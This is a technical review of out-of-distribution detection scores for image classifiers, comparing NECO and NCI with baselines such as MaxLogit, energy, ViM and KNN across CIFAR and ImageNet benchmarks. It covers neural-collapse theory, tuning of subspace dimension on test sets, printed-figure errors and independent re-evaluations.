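How much the ratio varies across inputs depends on the subspace dimension $d$. As $d$ grows, the subspace contains more of every input's feature vector, whether the input is familiar or not. At $d = D$ the subspace is the whole feature space, so the ratio is 1 for every input and the product equals MaxLogit.

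This limit matters when researchers tune $d$ on the test data. Ben Ammar and colleagues chose $d$ separately for each combination of network, training set and OOD test set, taking the value with the lowest FPR95 on that test set and breaking ties by AUROC. If such a search includes $d = D$, MaxLogit is one of the candidates, so the tuned product cannot have a higher FPR95 than MaxLogit. Part of the product's advantage in the ablation could therefore come from the tuning. On DeiT, the best $d$ was 710 for SUN and 730 for Places365, out of 768. The tuned product was therefore close to MaxLogit, and it improved the AUROC by less than one point on both sets.

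### The best subspace is much larger than the simplex

For a CIFAR-10 classifier the simplex has nine dimensions, and under exact collapse $d = 9$ is the right choice. The values that worked best were much larger. A feature in a random direction has on average $d/D$ of its squared length in the subspace, so its ratio is about

$$\sqrt{d/D}.$$

The table compares this baseline at the simplex dimension and at the best $d$. "Other CIFAR set" means CIFAR-100 for the networks trained on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 for those trained on CIFAR-100.

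| Training data and network | Simplex dimension | Best $d$, other CIFAR set | Best $d$, SVHN | Random ratio at simplex dimension | Random ratio at best $d$, other CIFAR set | Random ratio at best $d$, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9 | 130 | 250 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 9 | 40 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 99 | 150 | 470 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
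| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 99 | 130 | 260 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

With $d = 9$ on a ResNet-18, an unfamiliar feature in a random direction would score 0.13, far below a familiar feature near 1. With $d = 470$ it would score 0.96, because the subspace leaves out only 42 of the 512 feature dimensions. The score then measures how much of a feature lies in those 42 directions, which are the ones training images use least. This can still detect unfamiliar inputs, since familiar features may have almost nothing in those directions. But it is a residual detector of the kind that Wang and colleagues built before anyone connected the idea to neural collapse, and the 99 dimensions of the simplex have no special role in it.

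The best $d$ also changes with the test set. The simplex is a property of the training data, so if it determined which directions matter, one value of $d$ should be best for every OOD set. For SwinV2 on ImageNet-1K, the best value was 70 for ImageNet-O and 670 for Places365. For ViT-B it ranged from 140 to 490. These values are all well below 999, so the principal subspace for ViT-B cannot contain all the class directions. It keeps the directions in which the training features vary most, and these probably separate broad groups of classes better than similar individual classes.

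### Reasons to discount the large values

The published values of $d$ make the conflict with the simplex look somewhat larger than it is. Ben Ammar and colleagues found that AUROC and FPR95 stay roughly constant above a certain $d$, and they take the bend in the curve as the best estimate of the simplex dimension. Where the curve is flat, small fluctuations determine the best $d$, so a best value of 470 is compatible with almost equal results at 150.

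NuSA, which has no $d$ to choose, gives some evidence on this point. It projects features onto the span of the weight vectors, which has at most ten dimensions for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of both scores on the same ResNet-18 networks.

| Training data | OOD set | MaxLogit | NuSA | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.36 | 85.65 | 86.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.73 | 95.77 | 95.92 |
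| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.44 | 70.32 | 70.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.24 | 88.44 | 88.57 |

If NuSA used the plain weight span, a subspace about as large as the simplex did nearly as well as one tuned to each test set. But the same paper reports an AUROC of 90.92% for NuSA on the ImageNet-1K ViT-B, where 1,000 weight vectors in 768 dimensions should leave nothing outside their span for it to measure. The implementation must therefore differ from a plain projection in some way, which weakens this evidence.

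The table also suggests that the ResNet-18 results for NECO use the ratio without MaxLogit. NECO stays within a point of NuSA in every row, even where MaxLogit is five points better or eleven points worse. For the CIFAR-100 network and CIFAR-10 images, NECO's FPR95 was 85.70% and MaxLogit's was 83.12%, though a tuned product of the ratio and MaxLogit should have been able to match MaxLogit. Ben Ammar and colleagues justify the MaxLogit factor mainly by the needs of vision transformers, so leaving it out for a ResNet-18 would be consistent with their argument. If this reading is right, the ratio alone detects house numbers well but classes similar to the training classes poorly.

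### Weak directions that survive collapse

Incomplete collapse gives one reason why a subspace larger than the simplex could help. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) compared three ten-class networks at the end of an early training phase and at the point where NC1 fell below a threshold. The paper measured the number of dimensions in two ways. Numerical rank counts the directions whose strength exceeds a fixed cut-off, here $10^{-4}$. The participation ratio weighs directions by their variance $\lambda_i$:

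$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio stayed near 9 between the two points, while the numerical rank fell from 105–138 to 45–50. These results are compatible: nine directions with variance 1 and forty with variance 0.001 have a participation ratio of 9.08 but a numerical rank of 49. So a network can have a participation ratio near 9 and still place familiar images slightly outside the nine main directions, along about forty weak ones. With $d = 9$, NECO counts any variation along those weak directions as a sign of unfamiliarity. A larger $d$ can include them, which would justify a $d$ of about 50 for such networks. The best values for the ResNet-18 were 130 and 250, so either that network had collapsed less or the flat curve accounts for the rest of the difference.

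### The 90% rule

For practical use, Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest choosing $d$ by keeping enough components to explain 90% of the training variance. This rule needs only ID data, so it answers the objection that nobody can tune $d$ on unfamiliar inputs that have not yet appeared.

For a well-collapsed network, the 90% rule would choose a very different $d$ from those in Ben Ammar and colleagues' results. Suppose that differences between classes make up more than 90% of the variance of a CIFAR-10 classifier's features. These differences lie in nine dimensions, so the first nine principal components capture at least that much variance and the rule gives $d \le 9$, compared with tuned values of 40 to 250. With 1,000 classes and exact collapse, the rule keeps only 900 of the 999 equally strong directions. Ben Ammar and colleagues infer from the flat curves that a single $d$ per network would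 perform about as well as their tuned values. That is plausible above the threshold where the curve flattens, but the 90% rule could choose a smaller $d$.

### A near tie with energy on DenseNet

Liu and Qin tested NECO on two DenseNet-101 classifiers with the six OpenOOD test sets for CIFAR. Its results nearly match those of the energy score, which uses no geometry. On CIFAR-10 the average AUROC was 92.10% for NECO and 92.00% for energy. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 77.16% and 76.91%, calculated from the per-dataset figures (the paper prints 77.30% for NECO). The two scores differ by at most 0.8 points on any OOD set. The average FPR95 values were also close, at 30.1% for NECO and 30.5% for energy on CIFAR-10, and 64.2% and 64.5% on CIFAR-100. These averages also come from the per-dataset figures, because two of the printed ones, 33.82% for NECO and 94.47% for energy, do not match their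 rows.

Liu and Qin did not report MaxLogit on these networks, but energy is a fair substitute because the two usually agree closely. The near tie implies that the ratio hardly changed the ranking produced by the logits. By the logarithm formula, the ratio must have varied little from image to image compared with the largest logit.

The unfamiliar features may lie inside the principal subspace, like input C of the toy classifier, so that the ratio contains no useful evidence. Or the ratio may contain evidence that the variation in the logits hides. The results on texture photographs support the second explanation. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, energy detected the textures with an AUROC of 69.63% and NECO with 70.40%, but ViM, which also uses the residual, reached 93.12%. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the figures were 85.49%, 85.87% and 95.16%. The texture features lay far enough outside the principal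 subspace for ViM to detect them, but this barely affected NECO's product. The residual was less useful on the other OOD sets, and ViM did worse than energy on MNIST digits with both networks.

Class directions were also informative on the DenseNets. fDBD, which under exact collapse ranks inputs by their cosine with the predicted class, scored 94.27% and 82.63%, 2.3 and 5.7 points above energy. Class geometry could therefore contribute more on DenseNet than the small contribution of NECO's ratio suggests.

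### Distance, angle and weight length in NCI

Liu and Qin compared three ways of measuring how close a centred feature lies to its predicted class, without the norm term, on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50. The simplest is the negative distance to the point where their theorem places a collapsed feature:

$$-\big\| (h - \mu_G) - \lambda_{\hat c}\, w_{\hat c} \big\|.$$

This distance had an average AUROC of 75.24% over the five OpenOOD test sets, and only 54.69% on SSB-hard. The cosine averaged 83.31%. pScore, which multiplies the cosine by the length of the weight vector, averaged 84.41%.

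Even with a perfect estimate of $\lambda_{\hat c}$, which Liu and Qin consider the weak point, distance to the class mean would have a simpler problem. Suppose a feature points exactly along its class direction but lies twice as far from the global mean as the class mean does. It is then as far from the class mean as a feature at the global mean, which has no class direction. The cosine ignores length and gives the long feature the highest possible score. On a network where familiar features vary in length, distance penalises some of the most confidently classified images.

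pScore improves on the cosine by 1.1 points, with the largest gain on iNaturalist (90.43% to 92.67%). Under exact collapse the two scores would rank inputs identically, so this part of NCI's performance comes from a departure from the simplex.

On this network, the class direction alone detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as the logits, with pScore at 84.41% and MaxLogit at 84.33%. Up to a constant for each class, MaxLogit is pScore times the length of the centred feature. Including that length changes which images the detector catches but does not improve detection on average.

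### The norm term

NCI adds the norm term $\alpha \|h\|_1$ instead of multiplying pScore by a length. The table shows the effect of this term in percent, averaged over each benchmark's test sets.

| Training data and network | AUROC, pScore | AUROC, with norm term | FPR95, pScore | FPR95, with norm term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.47 | 90.46 | 36.26 | 36.27 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.41 | 88.56 | 45.58 | 39.25 |
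| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B | 93.26 | 93.64 | 29.81 | 28.79 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin v2 | 78.87 | 80.97 | 69.67 | 65.83 |

The norm term adds 4.2 points on ResNet-50, 2.1 on Swin v2, 0.4 on ViT-B and almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Liu and Qin argue that pScore depends on tight clusters and that the norm makes up for weak clustering, as in ResNet-50, whose clusters are looser than the CIFAR-10 network's. They also say that validation picks a low $\alpha$ where the norm doesn't help. But validation picked a larger $\alpha$ for CIFAR-10 ($10^{-2}$) than for ImageNet-1K ($10^{-3}$), so a smaller weight can't explain the smaller effect on CIFAR-10. The term may have almost no effect there because the features are short or similar in length.

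Changing $\alpha$ near its chosen value has little effect on detection. On ResNet-50, the average AUROC stayed between 88.23% and 88.59% as $\alpha$ went from $0.6 \times 10^{-3}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$.

Liu and Qin's comparison of norms does not support their argument that familiar features need length to form a simplex. The size of a simplex is measured by Euclidean length ($L_2$), but using the Euclidean norm raised the average only from 84.41% to 85.80%. Using the largest absolute entry of the feature ($L_\infty$) did not raise it.

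A short calculation shows why the $L_1$ norm is a poor measure of the simplex in a ResNet. ResNet features have no negative entries, so $\|h\|_1$ is simply the sum of the entries, which is a linear function of $h$. The average of a linear function is its value at the average, and therefore

$$\operatorname{avg} \|h\|_1 = \|\mu_G\|_1$$

over the training images. Enlarging the simplex around a fixed global mean leaves the average $L_1$ norm unchanged. The connection is not entirely absent, since a larger simplex eventually needs a larger global mean to keep every entry non-negative. But the norm term mainly measures the total activation of the last layer. For two features of equal Euclidean length, it favours the one whose activation spreads over more units, and none of NC1 to NC4 predicts that familiar images should have that property.

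### The norm term without class directions

On ResNet-50, the $L_1$ norm alone had an average AUROC of 78.91%, so it is a moderately good detector even though it uses no information about classes. On SSB-hard it did better than pScore, 68.80% to 66.81%, and the two together reached 73.90%. On NINCO, the other near-OOD set, it reached only 68.28%, compared with 80.20% for pScore.

Liu and Qin also added the norm term to KNN, which uses neither weight vectors nor class labels. Averaging the individual results gives a rise from 82.43% to 85.37%, although the paper prints the second figure as 86.37%. This 2.9-point gain is smaller than the 4.2 points for pScore, but close enough to show that most of the norm's benefit does not depend on the geometry that motivates NCI.

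This comparison also isolates the value of the class directions. On average, pScore led KNN by 2.0 points without the norm term, and NCI led by 3.2 points with it. But KNN was better at detecting texture photographs, with an AUROC of 96.49% against 91.87% for pScore, and it still led by 1.2 points there after both scores received the norm term.

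## What the benchmarks show when models and test sets are shared

A comparison between detectors is fair only if they all score the same images with the same trained network and get the same amount of tuning. The published results for NECO and NCI only partly meet these conditions.

### NECO's results in its own paper

Ben Ammar and colleagues compared NECO with more than a dozen other post-hoc scores on the four ImageNet-1K networks and five OOD sets from their ablation. The table shows NECO's averages, in percent, beside the best result from any other score.

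| Network | AUROC, NECO | AUROC, best other score | FPR95, NECO | FPR95, best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 94.05 | 93.56 (ViM) | 27.51 | 29.46 (ViM) |
| SwinV2-B | 80.56 | 81.44 (ReAct) | 59.19 | 66.66 (MSP) |
| DeiT-B | 77.44 | 81.57 (Mahalanobis) | 63.90 | 67.52 (MaxLogit) |
| ResNet-50 | 78.89 | 80.74 (KL-Matching) | 71.36 | 70.86 (KL-Matching) |

ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the energy score. KL-Matching compares an input's predicted probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class.

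NECO had the lowest FPR95 on all three transformers but the highest AUROC only on ViT-B. Its AUROC ranked third on SwinV2 and ResNet-50 and fifth on DeiT, behind even MSP, which reached 79.05%.

NECO's half-point lead in AUROC on ViT-B could come from tuning. NECO used the subspace dimension that worked best on each test set, whereas ViM used the dimension its own paper recommends, and ASH, which prunes activations, used one threshold per network and training set. The 7.5-point improvement in FPR95 on SwinV2 is harder to explain by tuning.

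For the ResNet-18 networks, Ben Ammar and colleagues claim that NECO's AUROC is at least 1.28 points above the baselines on CIFAR-10 and that its FPR95 is 8.67 points below the best baseline on CIFAR-100. Both figures compare NECO with ViM. NECO's lead over NuSA, the most similar method, was only 0.56 points of AUROC and 1.94 points of FPR95.

### Exchanged figures in the DeiT results

Ben Ammar and colleagues also tested three transformers on eight ImageNet datasets from OpenOOD. Three of these contain familiar classes in a different form, such as corrupted photographs, drawings and a newly collected test set. In their table, MSP has a higher average AUROC than NECO on DeiT (77.04% against 75.94%), although they state that NECO outperforms all the baselines on average with every network.

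In the preprint, the DeiT part of that table also mistakenly swaps the textures and iNaturalist figures between Mahalanobis and ASH-P, between KL-Matching and ASH-S, and between GradNorm and ASH-B. For example, it lists an AUROC on iNaturalist of 14.55% for Mahalanobis and 90.32% for ASH-P, while the paper's other DeiT table lists the reverse for the same network and images.

Putting the figures back in their rows changes the averages over the eight datasets.

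| Score on DeiT-B | AUROC, printed | AUROC, corrected | FPR95, printed | FPR95, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 60.69 | 77.20 | 85.22 | 79.11 |
| MSP | 77.04 | 77.04 | 70.21 | 70.21 |
| KL-Matching | 61.74 | 76.61 | 81.71 | 71.57 |
| NECO | 75.94 | 75.94 | 65.55 | 65.55 |

NECO drops from second to fourth in AUROC but keeps the lowest FPR95.

The three datasets of familiar classes also affect the averages on the other two networks. A detector should not flag a newly collected photograph of a known class, so a high score on these datasets is not clearly a success. On the five datasets of new classes alone, NECO averages 94.13% on ViT-B, just ahead of ViM at 93.95%, and 81.94% on SwinV2, just behind Mahalanobis at 82.04%.

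### A competitor's runs on the OpenOOD networks

Liu and Qin retested NECO on two networks from OpenOOD, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They copied the results of older baselines from OpenOOD but ran NECO themselves. They had an interest in the outcome because their own method, NCI, competes with NECO. They do not say which subspace dimension they used for NECO. The table gives averages in percent over six OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet-1K.

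| Score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ImageNet-1K AUROC | ImageNet-1K FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.83 | 37.20 | 81.55 | 57.14 |
| Energy | 90.00 | 48.24 | 84.04 | 50.46 |
| KNN | 92.18 | 27.38 | 82.55 | 48.82 |
| ViM | 91.88 | 31.65 | 84.44 | 43.34 |
| ASH | 77.41 | 81.61 | 88.71 | 37.02 |
| Scale | 86.01 | 70.75 | 90.28 | 34.96 |
| NECO | 90.03 | 49.50 | 85.93 | 47.22 |
| NCI | 90.46 | 36.27 | 88.56 | 39.25 |

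The version of ASH used here sets the smaller activations in each feature vector to zero and enlarges the rest. Scale enlarges all the activations by a factor that depends on the largest ones. Both then compute the energy score.

On CIFAR-10, NECO's AUROC is almost the same as MSP's, but its FPR95 is 12 points higher. Energy has the same weakness, so NECO's MaxLogit factor is a likely cause. NCI came third on both benchmarks, behind KNN and ViM on CIFAR-10 and behind Scale and ASH on ImageNet-1K.

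Ben Ammar and colleagues had found the opposite order on their own CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, NECO had an AUROC of 86.61% and MSP 85.07% on their network, compared with 85.50% for NECO and 87.19% for MSP on the OpenOOD network. The two classifiers have nearly the same accuracy, 95.46% and 95.06%, so accuracy does not predict which score will do better. The two papers may also have run different versions of NECO, since the original ResNet-18 results appear to omit the MaxLogit factor.

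### Energy at 51% and at 91%

The two papers' results differ most for one baseline, the energy score. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, and with iNaturalist as the OOD set, the energy score's AUROC is 50.85% in Ben Ammar and colleagues' table and 90.63% in Liu and Qin's. On textures, the figures are 49.29% and 88.70%. NECO's AUROC differs far less, at 87.94% and 92.43% on iNaturalist and 88.09% and 89.18% on textures.

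Liu and Qin used PyTorch's default ResNet-50 and report an accuracy of 76.65%. Ben Ammar and colleagues do not identify their ResNet-50 or list its accuracy. PyTorch distributes two sets of ResNet-50 weights. The older set reaches about 76% accuracy, and the newer one reaches about 81% after longer training with label smoothing, which sets the training targets slightly below full confidence, and with images that mix two photographs. Liu and Qin link to the newer recipe, but their accuracy matches the older weights. The near-chance energy score suggests that Ben Ammar and colleagues used the newer weights or a network with similar training.

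A calculation shows how label smoothing can hurt energy more than MaxLogit. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for every other class. The network meets this target when the correct logit exceeds the others by $\ln 9001 \approx 9.1$. If the other logits are 0, then

$$s_{\text{energy}} = \ln(9001 + 999) = \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2.$$

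An unfamiliar image whose logits are all 0 has an energy score of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Adding 2.3 to each logit leaves the image's probabilities unchanged but raises its energy to 9.2, the same as the familiar image's. MaxLogit still separates the two, with a score of 2.3 for the unfamiliar image and 9.1 for the familiar one.

The training recipe also affects detectors other than the energy score. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), as reported by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, and no detector was best on every model. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes with strong regularisation such as mixed images.

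The two ResNet-50 rankings of NECO's competitors have little in common. Mahalanobis ranked second by AUROC (80.61%) on Ben Ammar and colleagues' network and last of 14 scores (60.38%) on Liu and Qin's. NECO's third place in its own paper is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank on another ResNet-50.

### What "best overall" means

Liu and Qin claim that NCI performs best overall, although it leads neither benchmark. They average each method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, which gives 89.51% for NCI, 88.16% for ViM, 88.15% for Scale and 87.98% for NECO. ReAct would have about 88.24% by the same calculation, so NCI leads by more than a point.

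The average gives each benchmark half the weight. With a weight $w$ on ImageNet-1K, a detector's overall score is

$$(1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{CIFAR-10}} + w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ImageNet}}.$$

NCI has the highest score for any $w$ between about 0.26 and 0.72. ViM or KNN leads when ImageNet-1K has less weight, and Scale leads when it has more. The claim is fairly robust to the choice of weights, but it depends on the metric. Averaging FPR95 the same way gives 37.5% for ViM, 37.8% for NCI, 47.2% for MSP and 48.4% for NECO.

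An average over benchmarks is useful to someone who must choose one detector before knowing which classifier it will monitor. Scale would be a better choice for an ImageNet ResNet-50 like the one in OpenOOD, and KNN would be better for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

A change in training can matter more than the choice among these scores. Liu and Qin also ran NCI on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with T2FNorm, a method that normalises features during training. NCI's AUROC rose from 88.79% to 92.72% on near-OOD sets and from 91.30% to 97.56% on far-OOD sets. On the ordinary network, every score in the table has a lower AUROC than NCI achieved with T2FNorm.

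### Near-OOD and far-OOD sets

The averages combine near and far sets, on which the detectors rank differently. The table gives AUROC in percent, calculated from Liu and Qin's results for each dataset.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
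| Scale | 82.2 | 87.9 | 81.4 | 96.2 |
| NECO | 86.9 | 91.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| NCI | 88.8 | 91.3 | 78.7 | 95.5 |

NECO and NCI are practically tied on the near sets of ImageNet-1K. NECO is ahead on SSB-hard, the harder of the two near sets, with 74.79% against 73.90%. NCI's advantage on this benchmark comes entirely from the far sets. KNN and ViM, which do best on CIFAR-10, are both worse than MSP on the near sets of ImageNet-1K.

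On the near sets of CIFAR-10, NECO is 1.2 points worse than MSP, and NCI is 0.8 points better. The unseen classes in these sets resemble the training classes, so their features may well lie inside the class-mean subspace. KNN, which uses neither class means nor weight vectors, does better than both NECO and NCI.

### Transformers and DenseNets

Liu and Qin ran a second comparison on two vision transformers, a ViT-B and a Swin v2, with the same five ImageNet OOD sets.

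| Score | ViT-B AUROC | ViT-B FPR95 | Swin v2 AUROC | Swin v2 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 91.44 | 34.28 | 75.88 | 75.70 |
| ViM | 93.31 | 30.30 | 75.76 | 75.96 |
| ASH | 93.14 | 35.58 | 56.57 | 92.74 |
| Scale | 94.09 | 27.27 | 76.71 | 75.97 |
| NCI | 93.64 | 28.79 | 80.97 | 65.83 |

NCI leads clearly on Swin v2 and comes second to Scale on ViT-B. (The printed ViT-B figures for textures repeat the next column for every score except ViM. The averages imply an AUROC of 90% to 91% on textures instead, so the error does not seem to have affected them.)

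The comparison leaves out MSP, MaxLogit, energy and NECO, whose own paper reports its best results on a ViT-B. Both papers test ViM on the same five OOD sets, which allows a rough indirect comparison. NECO beat ViM by 0.2 points on Ben Ammar and colleagues' ViT-B and by 3.0 points on their SwinV2, while NCI beat ViM by 0.3 and 5.2 points on Liu and Qin's networks. These gaps do not show which detector would do better on a shared transformer, because the networks differ. Ben Ammar and colleagues' ViT-B has an accuracy of 83.84%, and Liu and Qin's has 81.14%.

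On the two DenseNet-101 classifiers, NCI had the highest average AUROC, with 94.49% for CIFAR-10 and 83.26% for CIFAR-100, but it beat fDBD by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. The CIFAR-100 classifier did poorly with NCI when the OOD images came from similar classes. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set, NCI reached 69.84%, compared with 74.11% for MSP, 73.77% for NECO and 75.83% for fDBD. Its CIFAR-100 average was still high because it detected digits and house numbers much better than MSP did.

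### Latency

Liu and Qin measured the time per image, in milliseconds, on a Tesla T4 graphics processor.

| Network | MSP | NCI | Scale | ASH | NECO | ViM | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 | 6.85 | 6.84 | 7.01 | 7.02 | 9.55 | 9.55 | 10.31 |

The ImageNet figure for KNN comes from an older paper, so the hardware may differ. NCI takes almost the same time as MSP, while NECO adds 0.17 milliseconds on the ResNet-18 and 2.70 milliseconds (39%) on the ResNet-50.

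The matrix multiplication to which Liu and Qin attribute NECO's extra time involves too little arithmetic to explain it. Projecting from 2,048 to 1,000 dimensions takes about 2 million multiplications, while ResNet-50 itself performs about 4 billion per image. If the projection ran at the same speed as the network, it would take about 0.003 milliseconds. Most of the 2.70 milliseconds probably comes from overhead, such as moving features between processors. A better implementation could remove much of NECO's disadvantage, but NCI would still need less arithmetic and would not have to store a projection matrix.

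### A comparison of 22 scores

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who designed neither NECO nor NCI, first released their benchmark in November 2025. A revised version covers 22 scores, including both detectors. Eleven use the logits or probabilities, and the other eleven use the features. The researchers trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The main networks were a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights.

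The VGG-13 was trained in three ways. ConfidNet uses ordinary cross-entropy and adds a separate output that learns to predict confidence. The DeVries method lets the network blend its prediction with the true label but penalizes it for doing so. Deep Gamblers lets the network abstain. Each combination of network and training method was run five times with different random seeds.

The six OOD sets that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier list are iSUN, SVHN, Places365, textures and two versions of LSUN, including the resized one that OpenOOD excluded because of its artefacts. They grouped the sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. SVHN counts as mid for the CIFAR classifiers and far for Tiny ImageNet. Because the grouping depends on which sets are available, "near" here does not mean the same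 as in OpenOOD.

They define NECO as the ratio alone and chose its subspace dimension on ID validation data. This avoids the original paper's tuning on test sets, but it also means that no OOD images guided the choice. They also chose each classifier's dropout setting separately for each score. (Dropout switches off random units during training.) On CIFAR-10, for example, they trained the VGG-13s for NECO with dropout and those for fDBD without it. The main ranking therefore compares scores that use the same architecture and training data, but not always the same trained network.

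**The metric.** Their main metric, AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve), starts from the most familiar-looking inputs and accepts more and more of them. At each stage it records the share of all inputs that the detector has wrongly accepted, and then it averages over the stages. They count only correctly classified ID inputs, so every wrongly accepted input is OOD. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs in the mix, an OOD input outranks on average half of the other OOD inputs and a share $1-\text{AUROC}$ of the ID inputs, which gives

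$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{\pi^2}{2} + \pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

For a given network and OOD set, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC, so its rankings can be compared with the AUROC results of the other papers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the scores within each combination of OOD set, training method, training data and metric. They use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, Conover's test compares every pair of scores at the 5% level. The resulting "top clique" is a set of scores that do not differ significantly from the winner or from one another. The pairwise tests include no adjustment for the large number of comparisons. Such an adjustment could add scores to a top clique but not remove any, so absence from one is weak evidence that a score is worse.

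On convolutional networks, energy and MaxLogit won most consistently on near sets. The leaders on mid and far sets included fDBD and CTM, which scores the cosine between a feature and a class mean. CTM and energy were among the scores most often in the top cliques under all three training methods, and fDBD was under two. NECO, NCI and NNGuide, a score that uses nearby training features, came next. Scores based on class directions thus did well, as NCI's theory would suggest, but NCI was not the best of them.

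Residual and reconstruction scores led on the fine-tuned vision transformers. A nonlinear version of the PCA reconstruction error led in three of the four mid groups, and ViM and Residual were prominent on far sets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do not name NECO or NCI among the leaders.

The weak result for NCI fits its theory, which assumes that weight vectors align with the class means (NC3). On a measure of this alignment where 0 is perfect, the VGG-13s averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 and the transformers between 0.85 and 1.27. NECO's absence is harder to explain, since it uses the same residual as ViM and did best on transformers in its own paper. The cause could be the choice of dimension on ID data or the division by feature length.

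Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the PCA score usually improved when they measured reconstruction error from a subspace fitted to the predicted class rather than to all classes. It improved in all 32 comparisons on the VGG-13s and in 26 of 32 on the transformers. This supports NCI's premise that the predicted class matters, even though the improved score is a residual.

### Can collapse measurements choose the detector?

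Collapse measurements correlate with detector rankings. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier controlled for both the training dataset and ID performance, the correlation remained significant for three of their four kinds of network and training.

They then fitted a simple predictor to the VGG-13s, which takes a classifier's collapse measurements and returns a shortlist of scores. They measured its regret, the gap in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best score overall, on ResNet-18s that were not used in the fitting.

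| OOD group | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | CTM every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The predictor reduced the regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, the strongest single score. Much of that gain comes from shortlisting about eight of the 22 scores instead of choosing one. Compared with a random shortlist of the same size, the predictor reduced the regret by 36% on near and mid sets and 65% on far sets. The regret is calculated using the best score on the shortlist, but a user would still have to choose one.

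The fitted coefficients associate CTM with strong collapse and close alignment between class means and weight vectors, and NCI and fDBD with networks where the two differ. This is awkward for NCI because NCI's derivation assumes that the means and weight vectors coincide. One possible explanation is that the weight vectors contain extra information when they differ from the means, whereas under full alignment CTM measures the same direction.

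The predictor did not transfer well beyond similar convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, it did about as well as a random shortlist. On the ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++ was the best score most often, in 34% of cases.

### Other independent runs

In the recent tests already described, both Peng and colleagues and Yang, Kar and colleagues report lower averages for NECO and NCI than the detectors' own papers do, but they also use different test sets. Individual datasets allow a closer comparison, so the table gives NECO's AUROC in percent from three papers for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

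| Who ran NECO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Ammar and colleagues | 87.94 | 88.09 |
| Liu and Qin | 92.43 | 89.18 |
| Peng and colleagues | 69.4 | 95.7 |

The three runs differ by 23 points on iNaturalist. Poor logits cannot explain the low value, since MaxLogit did well on the same images. Wang and colleagues found that the residual alone also does well on textures and poorly on iNaturalist. The subspace ratio may therefore have had more influence than MaxLogit in Peng and colleagues' run, perhaps because of a different subspace dimension or origin. Without a fixed rule for these settings, two groups can test NECO on the same architecture and images and reach opposite conclusions.
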